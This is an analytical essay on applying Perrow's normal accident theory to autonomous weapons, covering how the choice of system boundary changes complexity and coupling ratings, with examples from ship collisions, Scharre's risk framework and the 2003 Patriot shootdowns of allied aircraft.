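# Choosing the system boundary when classifying autonomous weapons for accident risk

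## Normal accidents and the chart of complexity and coupling

Normal accident theory is an account of why certain technologies have serious accidents that nobody foresaw and that more training or safety devices might not have prevented. The American sociologist Charles Perrow began developing it while advising the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. It rests on two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack between parts, so that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a technology high in both will eventually have an accident that its safeguards cannot stop.

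Researchers have since applied the theory to weapons that choose their own targets, as in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Analysts who do this have to decide what counts as the system, because the same weapon can rate differently depending on how much of its surroundings they include.

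Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even though they are rare. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he compares them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once.

### The two properties

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the traits of complex systems alongside those of linear systems, whose parts affect each other in an expected and visible order.

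| Complex system | Linear system |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parts stand close together | Parts stand apart |
| One component serves several others (common-mode connections) | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems stay separate |
| Few substitutes | Easy substitution |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls do several jobs and interact | Each control does one job |
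| Operators infer what is happening from indirect readings | Operators see it directly |
| People understand the process only in part | People understand it well |

Common-mode connections are both efficient and dangerous because one component serves several subsystems. A heat exchanger shared by two subsystems saves fuel, but when it breaks, it disrupts both, and operators see the two sets of symptoms mixed together. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables or gives false information to several supposedly independent parts at once.

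Physical closeness alone can cause similar damage. Perrow describes how the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The designers had not intended the cargo tank and the engine room to interact.

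Complexity in this sense is different from sophistication. Perrow calls building F-16 fighters linear, though it is difficult, and calls a university complex, though it has little advanced machinery. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in any system are linear. The Ohio University review of *Normal Accidents* suggests that 90 percent of interactions may be linear in systems prone to these accidents, compared with 99 percent in safer ones.

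For coupling, Perrow's list is shorter.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delay is possible |
| Steps follow a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Some slack |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | People can improvise them |
| Substitutes are few and planned in advance | People can find substitutes on the spot |

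The last two rows matter most once something has gone wrong. People can rescue a loosely coupled system with whatever is at hand, but in a tightly coupled one they depend largely on measures the designers planned in advance without foreseeing the failure now under way.

### Three Mile Island and two kinds of accident

At Three Mile Island, two pumps stopped in the secondary cooling loop, which carries heat away from the reactor's own loop. Emergency pumps started, but their water was blocked by valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor's loop. A relief valve opened to let coolant out, as it should, and then stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. All of this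 happened within thirteen seconds. Coolant escaped for 140 minutes, and the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do when a surge tank seemed about to fill. More than half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and argues that the plant would have coped easily with any one of them alone. This makes it a system accident, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated.

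A component failure accident also begins with a broken part and may involve several, but the failures follow a sequence that people could have anticipated. If a dam's wall gives way, engineers understand what happens next even when they can't stop it. Such accidents are far more common than system accidents. The Ohio review reports Perrow's estimates that American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year and that about a tenth of these described accidents, meaning damage to a whole subsystem or more. Perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents, and nearly all of these were minor.

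People who borrow the theory often overlook this distinction. UNIDIR illustrates the danger of complex, tightly coupled systems with the Chernobyl meltdown and the loss of two space shuttles. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow denies that Chernobyl or the *Challenger* disaster was a system accident, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. So a disaster in a complex, tightly coupled system counts as evidence for the theory only if the analyst can show that the failures interacted and that nobody could reasonably have expected them to.

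### The chart

Perrow's complexity and coupling chart has four cells, with interactions running from linear to complex on one axis and coupling from loose to tight on the other.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose** | Assembly line | University |

A dam is linear because its failures are comprehensible, and tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a breach once it has begun. A nuclear plant is complex because its parts can interact in hidden ways, and tightly coupled because its reactions cannot be delayed. Perrow puts military early warning in the same cell. A university is complex because it often produces surprises, but loosely coupled because a dean can retract a bad decision and another teacher can take over a class. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and loosely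 coupled because the manufacturer can usually switch materials or buy a missing part.

Perrow based these placements on judgment, not measurement. He puts the assembly line among loosely coupled systems, but the Ohio review uses it as an example of efficient tight coupling, because a line that does not react at once to a breakdown produces a long run of defective goods. Both descriptions are reasonable, and they stress different features of the same factory.

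Perrow admitted a worse problem in a footnote, which Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) quote at length in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. He may have inferred some ratings from a rough idea of how often each technology had system accidents, then looked for the complexity and coupling to match. If so, the chart cannot explain those accidents. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her co-authors add that Perrow rates whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. For example, he classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but they reply that spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs.

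Some researchers have tried to measure complexity and coupling. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes an index that Wolf built for oil refineries by counting process units, pipes and junctions. Refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more fires, explosions and toxic releases, which supports Perrow. In Sammarco's own experiment, 32 people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of fifteen measures of the system's structure correlated with their answers. But Wolf's index works only for refineries, and Sammarco's measures cover complexity but not coupling. Neither gives a scale for comparing a missile battery with a power grid, so a weapon's position on the chart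 can be judged only by the reasons the analyst gives for it.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The main rival to Perrow's view is high reliability theory, which Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others developed from studies of organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attribute this safety record to constant attention to small failures, heavy training, backup equipment and people, and a willingness to let those closest to a problem decide. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Perrow doubts that an organization can combine this local discretion with the central control that some systems also need, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the center, while complexity requires discretion on the spot, where people can make sense of a strange combination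 of small faults.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and sided with Perrow. Leveson and colleagues are less sure that such a record can show which theory is right, because the same near misses could be evidence of luck or of defences that worked.

Their criticism of the reliability researchers is more convincing. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because engineers loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The carriers, too, were on peacetime exercises, when a commander can postpone flights in bad weather. Commanders have less of that flexibility in war, which seriously limits what anyone can infer from carriers about weapons in combat.

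Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also criticize Perrow, calling his conclusion "overly pessimistic" because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. They accept that backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling or fit interlocks that block a dangerous action, and many of these steps make a system less complex.

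This seems right as an objection to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it is a little unfair to Perrow. His encyclopedia entry recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and says that many industries have done so over time. The remaining dispute is about how much simpler designs sacrifice. Dulac and colleagues think they can usually achieve the same basic goals, while Leveson and colleagues concede that they are often less efficient and may fall short of the mission. For weapons the sacrifice could be large, because speed is often the reason for automating. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who chooses radio silence to preserve surprise, even though it means being unable to monitor a weapon and shut it down.

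Leveson also objects that Perrow's definitions assume something has to fail, whereas accidents involving software can happen without any failure. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, they produced a spurious signal, as was normal for the equipment. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications. An analyst of autonomous weapons therefore needs a broad definition of failure. UNIDIR takes one from a US Department of Defense directive, which includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions.

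### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UNIDIR uses similar wording but notes that states have not agreed on a definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says the term's meaning is still disputed in Washington. Because these weapons are designed to do harm, "accident" also needs a special meaning. UNIDIR uses it for a failure in which the weapon harms people its users did not mean to harm, or causes harm at a time or place they did not intend.

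Human control is commonly divided into three degrees, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described in a presentation to the United Nations (CNAS, 2015). With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human *on the loop*, the machine does not wait, but a person can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene. Only weapons of the last two kinds are autonomous under the definition above.

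The three degrees correspond closely to coupling. A machine that waits for approval has a built-in delay, which is the first item on Perrow's list for loose coupling. A supervisor who can only interrupt adds slack if there is time to notice the error, understand it and act. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which automation left operators busier and less aware of what the machine was doing. When the human is out of the loop, any slack has to come from the design.

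The loop describes one person and one machine, but UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled or to belong to larger systems that are. It also warns that planning software may influence the choice of target before launch, which a definition that starts at launch would miss. An analyst could therefore draw the system boundary in at least three places. The narrowest boundary contains a single weapon, with its sensors, its software and whatever it fires. A wider one contains the sensor-to-shooter network, which consists of the linked sensors, software, people and weapons that one side uses to detect, choose and attack targets. The widest includes the automated forces of two opponents, each reacting to the other.

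## What counts as the system, and why the rating depends on it

A system boundary is the line an analyst draws between a system and its surroundings. Applying normal accident theory requires one because Perrow's definition of an accident and his two ratings all refer to the system as a whole, so the analyst has to decide what the system includes.

### Parts, units, subsystems and systems

Perrow divides a system into four levels, which Ohio University's *Book Review* illustrates with a nuclear plant. A valve is a part. A steam generator is a unit, a collection of parts that together do one job. The secondary cooling system is a subsystem, which includes the steam generator, pumps, pipes and equipment for purifying the water. The plant is the system, with perhaps one or two dozen subsystems.

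Damage limited to a part or a unit is an incident, while damage to a subsystem or the whole system is an accident if it stops the system's output or forces someone to stop it promptly. *Complexity, Coupling, and Catastrophe* (2010), an engineer's blog post, explains that a broken part can halt an entire plant and still be only an incident, because the damage goes no higher than a unit.

Whether an event is an accident or an incident depends on the highest level of the system it damages, so it also depends on what the analyst counts as the system. The Ohio University review describes the nuclear fuel cycle as a system, from uranium mining through enrichment and reactor operation to waste storage. Within that system, a whole power plant is at most a subsystem and its secondary cooling at most a unit. Losing secondary cooling is therefore an accident if the system is the plant, but an incident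 if the system is the fuel cycle. Perrow's estimate that a tenth of event reports from American nuclear plants described accidents thus holds only if the plant is the system.

The same thing happens with a military radar that breaks down.

| System boundary | Level of the radar | Its breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| The radar set | System | Accident |
| An air-defence battery with one radar | Subsystem | Accident |
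| A national network with dozens of radars | Unit | Incident |

People can also fall at different levels. In the Ohio review, a miner counts as a part and a reactor operator as a subsystem, while the people who lived downwind of Chernobyl were victims outside the system. This makes weapons hard to rate, because they can kill the wrong people without being damaged. Suppose an autonomous weapon in perfect working order attacks a friendly patrol by mistake, which is called fratricide. If the system is the weapon, nothing in it has broken, but if the system is the army, the patrol is part of it and its destruction may be an accident on Perrow's scale. UNIDIR's definition of an accident covers any harm to people whom the users did not mean to harm, so it includes this attack under either boundary. Analysts who use Perrow's ratings should probably keep UNIDIR's definition, so that nobody can remove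 a death from the record by drawing a smaller boundary.

The list of parts also affects whether an accident is classed as a system accident or a component failure accident. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short comment from a computing group at Bielefeld University, points out that the interface between two parts can also count as a part. If a radar and a launcher use incompatible message formats, one analyst will see an unexpected interaction between two working machines, and another will see a faulty interface. Perrow's definitions offer a way to decide, because a component failure accident has to follow a sequence that people could have anticipated. Adding the interface to the parts list after the accident doesn't show that anyone could have anticipated its failure.

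### Overlapping entries on the chart

Perrow's chart rates aircraft separately from airways, the routes and traffic control that aircraft use. He classes aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, and airways as linear, though close to the middle of the chart. A single airplane therefore has a worse rating than the traffic system that contains thousands of them.

This makes sense if the entry for airways treats each airplane as one object with a position, a height and a speed. A controller doesn't need to know about the hydraulics. The interactions that remain at that scale are fairly visible, and separation rules have made them easier to manage. Perrow has changed the level of detail as well as the boundary, and an analyst who compares two entries on the chart needs to check for both changes.

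There are three military entries.

| Entry | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons accidents | Complex | Tight |
| Military early warning | Complex | Tight |
| Military adventures | Complex | Loose |

Perrow rates military adventures, meaning campaigns or expeditions, as loosely coupled, even though they use weapons and often rely on warning systems. This is probably because commanders have weeks or months in which they can postpone an attack, send other troops or give up an objective. None of those options helps a crew handling a damaged bomb. The military therefore has no single place on Perrow's chart, and a campaign's rating does not carry over to the weapons soldiers use in it.

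### Collisions between ships

Some accidents are hard to understand unless the system boundary includes a second party. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes "noncollision course collisions", in which two ships would have passed each other safely but turned and collided. He found that the mariners usually had reasonable explanations for what they did. Small failures had given them a false picture of the situation, and they steered sensibly based on it.

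The best-known example is probably the 1956 collision of the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* near the Nantucket lightship. They approached nearly head-on in fog, and each crew could see the other ship on radar. The officers of the *Andrea Doria* expected to pass right side to right side, so they turned left to widen the gap. The officers of the *Stockholm* expected to pass left side to left side, so they turned right for the same reason, and the two turns together closed the gap.

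The officers were partly at fault. The trade magazine WorkBoat's *Learning from Experience Part III* describes how both watches failed at the same time, making many wrong assumptions at relatively high speed in poor visibility. But one ship's mistakes cannot explain the collision on their own, because whether a left turn was dangerous depended on what the other ship did next.

In 1978 the US Coast Guard cutter *Cuyahoga* collided with the freighter *Santa Cruz II* in Chesapeake Bay. A law firm's account, Offshore Injury Firm's *What Causes Navigational Errors & Why They're Always Preventable*, stresses that the night was clear and that each crew could see the other ship by eye and on radar. The cutter's captain misread the freighter's lights and turned into its path, and nobody in his crew spoke up. The official findings in US Deadly Events' *USCG Cutter Cuyahoga hit/sunk by freighter Santa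 Cruz II* help explain the collision. The crew had too little training and experience for a training vessel, and the cutter's radio could not constantly monitor channel 13, which ships used to exchange navigational information. The radio fault makes little sense as a property of one ship, because missing channel 13 matters only if other ships transmit on it.

An analyst who treats one ship as the system puts the other in the surroundings, and can miss that the two respond to each other. That mutual response is a feedback loop, which is one of Perrow's signs of complexity. Each crew also has to infer the other's intentions from lights or a radar screen, which is another. The pair becomes tightly coupled as the ships approach, even though nothing changes inside either one. Ten miles apart, the crews have time for questions and corrections, but in the last minute or two they have almost none,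 because large ships turn and stop slowly.

Perrow describes a similar change in the loss of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*. Its captain took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing the tide could have meant waiting five days. He was going at full speed when fishing boats kept him from turning where he wanted. When he realized he had gone too far, the steering was still on automatic, and the ship hit the rocks. Perrow says the captain's choice brought subsystems closer together and used up slack, which moved the voyage toward the complex, tightly coupled cell of the chart.

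Yet he puts marine transport as a whole among the linear systems. Both judgments can be right, because most of a voyage takes place far from rocks and other ships. Someone who used the industry-wide rating to assess a crowded strait would underestimate the danger.

The problem persists despite modern equipment. *Normal Maritime Accidents in the Navy* (Johnsen, 2023) applies Perrow's theory to the 2017 collisions of the American destroyers *John S. McCain* and *Fitzgerald*. The causes it discusses include poor interaction with surrounding traffic and the navy's practice of switching off a system that identifies a ship to others. Warships have good military reasons to conceal themselves, but doing so deprives nearby crews of information they could use to avoid them.

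### What a wider boundary does to the two ratings

If an analyst adds parts to a system without removing any, the original interactions remain and the number of possible interactions rises. A system with *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parts make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Of the 145 new pairs, 100 connect an old part to a new one. In most of these pairs, the two parts will never affect each other.

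A wider boundary can still lower the complexity rating if the analyst bases it on the share of interactions that are complex. A weapon might have 1,000 interactions, of which 100 are complex, and a wider boundary might add 9,000 more, of which 90 are complex. The number of complex interactions would almost double, to 190, while their share would fall from 10 percent to 1.9 percent. Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree, which allows either measure. The number seems the better guide to accident risk, because including an army's payroll office would add many linear interactions, and so lower the share, without making any missile safer.

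Interactions left out by a narrow boundary can still affect the system. Perrow notes that even the most linear system has at least one source of complex interactions, its environment, which can affect many parts at once. He lists the environment as one of six kinds of component that can fail, along with design, equipment, procedures, operators, and supplies and materials. Extreme cold or enemy jamming may be outside a weapon's boundary and still cause a common-mode failure inside it.

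Coupling depends on how long a failure takes to cause harm and on what people can do in the meantime. Suppose a false reading takes one second to pass from a sensor to the targeting software and another second to reach the launcher, and an officer spends two minutes checking every target before launch. The delay is two seconds if the system boundary includes only the machines, and 122 seconds if it also includes the officer. With the officer included, the system is more loosely coupled, provided that two minutes is long enough to find the error.

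However, the officer adds slack only if they are on the path to firing. Someone who reads the firing log the next morning may belong to the wider system but adds no slack. If the software can bypass the officer in an emergency mode, the system remains tightly coupled whenever that mode is on.

A false alarm in the American early warning system in 1980 shows how much difference such a step can make. Perrow traces it to a 46-cent chip in a device that sent messages from NORAD, the North American air defence command, to other command posts. To check that the line was open, the device constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip began turning zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and NORAD's staff had no monitor to show them what the device was sending.

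If the system is defined as the device alone, it is very tightly coupled, because a wrong digit went straight to the command posts. The wider warning system also included satellites, radars and officers who could compare their readings. Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch, and the officers recognized the alarm as false in less than three minutes. Widening the boundary adds the aircraft, which make a far worse outcome possible, but it also adds the people and instruments that stopped the error.

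UNIDIR claims that at least some autonomous weapons would probably be complex and tightly coupled, or be embedded in broader systems that are. Evidence about a weapon's software might support the first possibility but would have little bearing on the second, which could be true of a very simple weapon in a complicated network. The remedies differ too, because a manufacturer can simplify a weapon but usually cannot add a delay to an army's chain of command. Elsewhere in the same paper, UNIDIR makes the stronger claim that autonomous weapons themselves are likely to be highly complex and very tightly coupled, so anyone who cites the paper should specify which claim they mean.

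UNIDIR also sorts possible causes of failure by where they arise. Its diagram includes coding errors, poorly designed controls, inadequate training, civilian objects that resemble targets, and jamming by adversaries. Including adversaries in the diagram does not make them part of the system, because a cause of failure can come from outside it.

### Four rules for drawing the boundary

One way to set the system boundary is to include whatever the designer controls. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) draws the boundary before identifying hazards, and recommends including the conditions over which the designer has some control. This is practical because someone can then act on every hazard inside the boundary. But the boundary depends on who the designer is. A shipbuilder controls the rudder and the bridge, while the authorities that write navigation rules control how two ships should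 pass. The contractor that builds a weapon and the defence ministry that buys it would likewise draw different boundaries, and a contractor could follow the rule conscientiously and still leave out most of what makes the weapon dangerous in use.

Another rule is to include everyone and everything that serves the same purpose. This fits the ordinary idea of a system as something organized to achieve a goal, and it gives a natural boundary around one side's armed forces. But purposes can change while the equipment stays the same. Dulac and colleagues observe that an aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise exists mainly to launch and land aircraft safely, whereas in war this goal becomes secondary to those of the larger operation. By this rule, the carrier is a system of its own in peacetime and a subsystem in war. It is also unclear whether the rule would count the two liners as one system,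 since they had different destinations but both crews wanted to avoid a collision.

A third approach comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In his example of a building, heat evens out quickly among the cubicles of one room but slowly between rooms, so an engineer can study each room separately over a few minutes but not over a day. This approach draws the system boundary where interactions are weakest over the period that matters. Two ships that are an hour apart therefore count as separate systems until they are about to meet.

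The interactions in Perrow's accidents are often absent until something breaks. On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, the cargo tank and the engine room did not interact until oil leaked from one to the other. Perrow also describes interactions that designers intended but that happen so rarely that everyone forgets them. At one nuclear plant, workers who wanted water for cleaning opened a faucet, and radioactive gas came out because other valves were in the wrong position. An analyst who measured interactions on an ordinary day would have missed both. The rule therefore has to cover how parts affect each other when they fail, which is much harder to observe.

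The last rule is to include everything that the harm can reach, which catches connections that nobody suspected. In the 1960s the US Army pumped contaminated water from an arsenal near Denver into a well two miles deep to dispose of it. Within six weeks, an area that had not had an earthquake for 81 years began having them almost daily. The water had forced open old cracks in the rock and allowed it to slip. Scientists suspected the well within a year, but the army denied the connection and kept pumping. Perrow calls such cases "eco-system" accidents and attributes them to an unanticipated expansion of the system's boundaries.

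But how far harm spreads can depend on luck. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow cites a government estimate that American plants had 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of the one at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. The wind, the warning time or the number of people nearby happened to differ from Bhopal. Harm can also reach people who play no part in causing it. Perrow counts future generations among the possible victims of radiation and toxic chemicals, but it would be odd to call them components of the plant.

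The four rules give different answers for the ships and the well.

| What to include | Two ships about to meet | The army's well |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer controls | One ship | The arsenal and the well |
| What serves the same purpose | One ship, or both if the purpose is safe passage | The arsenal and the well |
| What interacts most strongly | Both ships | The well and the rock around it |
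| What the harm can reach | Both ships, their passengers and perhaps the coast | The well, the rock and Denver |

For rating complexity and coupling, the strength of interactions is the best starting point for drawing the system boundary, as long as it includes interactions during failures, because the ratings describe interactions. The other boundary rules are more useful for deciding who can fix a problem, who is responsible for it and whom it endangers.

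### Whether the boundary makes the theory untestable

If analysts can choose among these rules, a critic may suspect that they can get any result they like. If a serious accident happens in a system that Perrow calls linear, his defenders can widen the boundary until they find a hidden interaction. If a complex, tightly coupled system runs safely for decades, they can redraw the boundary to include some slack and say that the coupling was loose all along. No accident record could then count against the theory.

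The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins makes a related complaint in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents it covers. He criticizes it again in *Issues in safety science*, where he includes it and the theory of high reliability organizations among widely cited theories that he considers problematic.

Perrow's own writing gives this complaint some support. His encyclopedia entry begins with a list of complex, tightly coupled systems that includes marine transport and the air transport system, with its weather information, traffic control and airfields. But the chart on the next page puts marine transport and airways on the linear side. He may have had a wider boundary in mind for the list than for the chart, but readers can't tell.

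The dispute over air traffic control is a better test of whether redrawing is always an evasion. Others had cited its safety record against Perrow, but Dulac and colleagues call the system loosely coupled, which makes the same record support him. This resembles the maneuver the critic describes, but they base the rating on design features that an analyst could check without knowing how many airplanes had crashed. Their argument would be worthless if the safety record were their only evidence of loose coupling.

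A rating that depends on a boundary can still be wrong. A country's unemployment rate differs from its capital's, for example, and economists can get either one wrong. An analyst must not change the boundary after seeing the result. Wolf's study of oil refineries met this condition reasonably well, because the refineries with high scores could have turned out to be the safer ones.

Accident investigations can also test the choice of boundary. If the pair of ships is the right system for explaining collisions, investigators should find many collisions in which both ships were in working order and each crew had a plausible reason for its last turn. If a jammed rudder or a sleeping officer caused nearly every collision, there would be little reason to look beyond the single ship.

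These replies defend the theory's comparative claim, that more complex and more tightly coupled systems have more system accidents, better than they defend its claim that such accidents are inevitable. Since a normal accident can be very rare, Perrow can respond to any safety record, however long, by saying that the accident has yet to come. Choosing the boundary carefully does not fix this, because the inevitability claim has no time limit. Someone who rates an autonomous weapon as complex and tightly coupled can reasonably expect it to have more system accidents than a simpler design with the same boundary and use, but cannot use the rating to predict when the first one will happen.

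## The single weapon as the unit of analysis

The narrowest system boundary includes one weapon, with its sensors, software and munitions, and anyone who operates it or can switch it off. Headquarters, friendly aircraft and the enemy are outside the boundary, but the analyst still has to consider them as conditions in which the weapon operates.

The American Patriot air and missile defence system shows what falls inside this boundary. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a radar that detects and identifies targets, a computer control station that manages the launch, and a missile that tracks the target with its own radar as it approaches. A Patriot battery combines these with launchers and a crew. Because the launchers can do little without the radar and the control station, it makes sense to treat the whole battery as one weapon.

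In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. It is an autonomous weapon, as defined here, only in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, doubts that this difference always holds in practice. He argues that a badly trained crew leaves the machine in control in either mode. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system and conclude that organizations can use the same technologies differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification, which an analyst who rated only the hardware would miss.

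### Scharre's framework

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets out the best-developed way of rating a single autonomous weapon. It defines a failure as any behaviour the operator did not intend, and uses four quantities to describe the risk.

The *probability of failure* is the chance of such behaviour in a particular environment. The *inherent hazard* is the harm that could follow if the weapon did its task wrongly, so a weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser. The *time from failure to corrective action* is how long it takes before a person can stop or correct the weapon. The *damage potential* is the harm the weapon could do in that time. It depends on the inherent hazard, the length of the delay, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

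Suppose a drone carries eight missiles, finds a target every ten minutes and begins mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones. If its supervisor can stop it 25 minutes after the first wrong attack, it makes three such attacks, at 0, 10 and 20 minutes. If nobody can stop it, it makes all eight.

As an illustration, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. He supposes that all four have the same seeker and software, and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets.

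| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time in the air | Wrong attacks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Operator | About 4.5 minutes | One per launch |
| Harpy loitering munition | Weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One per launch |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Operator | Many hours | One per approval |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | Weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

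Scharre says that the Harpy has a greater damage potential than the HARM because it can search more widely and for longer. This seems slightly inconsistent with his own definition, because each weapon can destroy only one wrong target, and the wider, longer search mainly raises the probability of finding one. The damage potential is clearly larger if several Harpies are already in the air, since their operators may be unable to recall them.

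The framework only partly matches Perrow's two ratings. A short time to corrective action counts as tight coupling only if the failure spreads faster than people can correct it. Complexity raises the probability of failure, because people find it harder to predict what a complicated weapon will do. Inherent hazard has no equivalent on Perrow's chart. A very simple weapon with a large magazine could therefore rate as linear and still have a high damage potential.

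Probability is the hardest of the four quantities to estimate. Scharre cites rates of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code for rigorously tested software. At those rates, the more than 20 million lines of code in the F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably never matter. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, states in a passage quoted by the software company LDRA that developers cannot base the failure probability of a software function on historical data. It recommends considering how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has.

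### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Scharre dates the shootdown to 24 March, but the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the time as 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was still 22 March in Britain.

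The Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. According to Scharre, the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the launch.

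Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April this arrangement contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and locked onto the nearby F/A-18.

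The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different, official explanation. According to a US Central Command summary, two batteries and a command center all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the center ordered the launch. In this version people intended to fire, while in Hawley's the automatic mode turned a preparatory order into an attack. The physicist Theodore Postol suggested, according to MIT Technology Review, that batteries close together picked up each other's radar signals and their computers matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. This could partly reconcile the two accounts. Hawley's seems more informative, because Central Command's summary did not explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, but the cause of the false track is still only probable.

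### Causes inside and outside the battery

The British inquiry into the Tornado found eight groups of contributory factors. The table sorts the main ones, together with those in Hawley's account of the F/A-18.

| Aircraft | Cause | Inside the battery? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Very broad criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile | Yes |
| Tornado | Missing codes for one type of IFF | Yes, though poor links to headquarters may have contributed |
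| Tornado | Training to fire early and trust the system | Yes, though the army designed it |
| Tornado | Communications equipment still in transit from the United States | Its absence was inside, the delay outside |
| Tornado | Faulty transponder on the aircraft | No |
| Tornado | Flight routes that ignored the Patriots' positions | No |
| Tornado | Weak rules of engagement | No |
| F/A-18 | Interference that created a false track | Probably not |
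| F/A-18 | Headquarters' order to make launchers ready | No |
| F/A-18 | Automatic mode that fired on that order | Yes |
| F/A-18 | Missile seeker that locked onto the jet | Yes |

Several of these causes were necessary for the accident, so the boundary affects which one an investigator is likely to blame. The Ministry of Defence says that a reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the launch. It also says that the criteria in Patriot's computer should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command attributes the misidentification to the transponder alone. Both explanations are defensible, but a battery designer who read only Central Command's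 would find nothing to fix.

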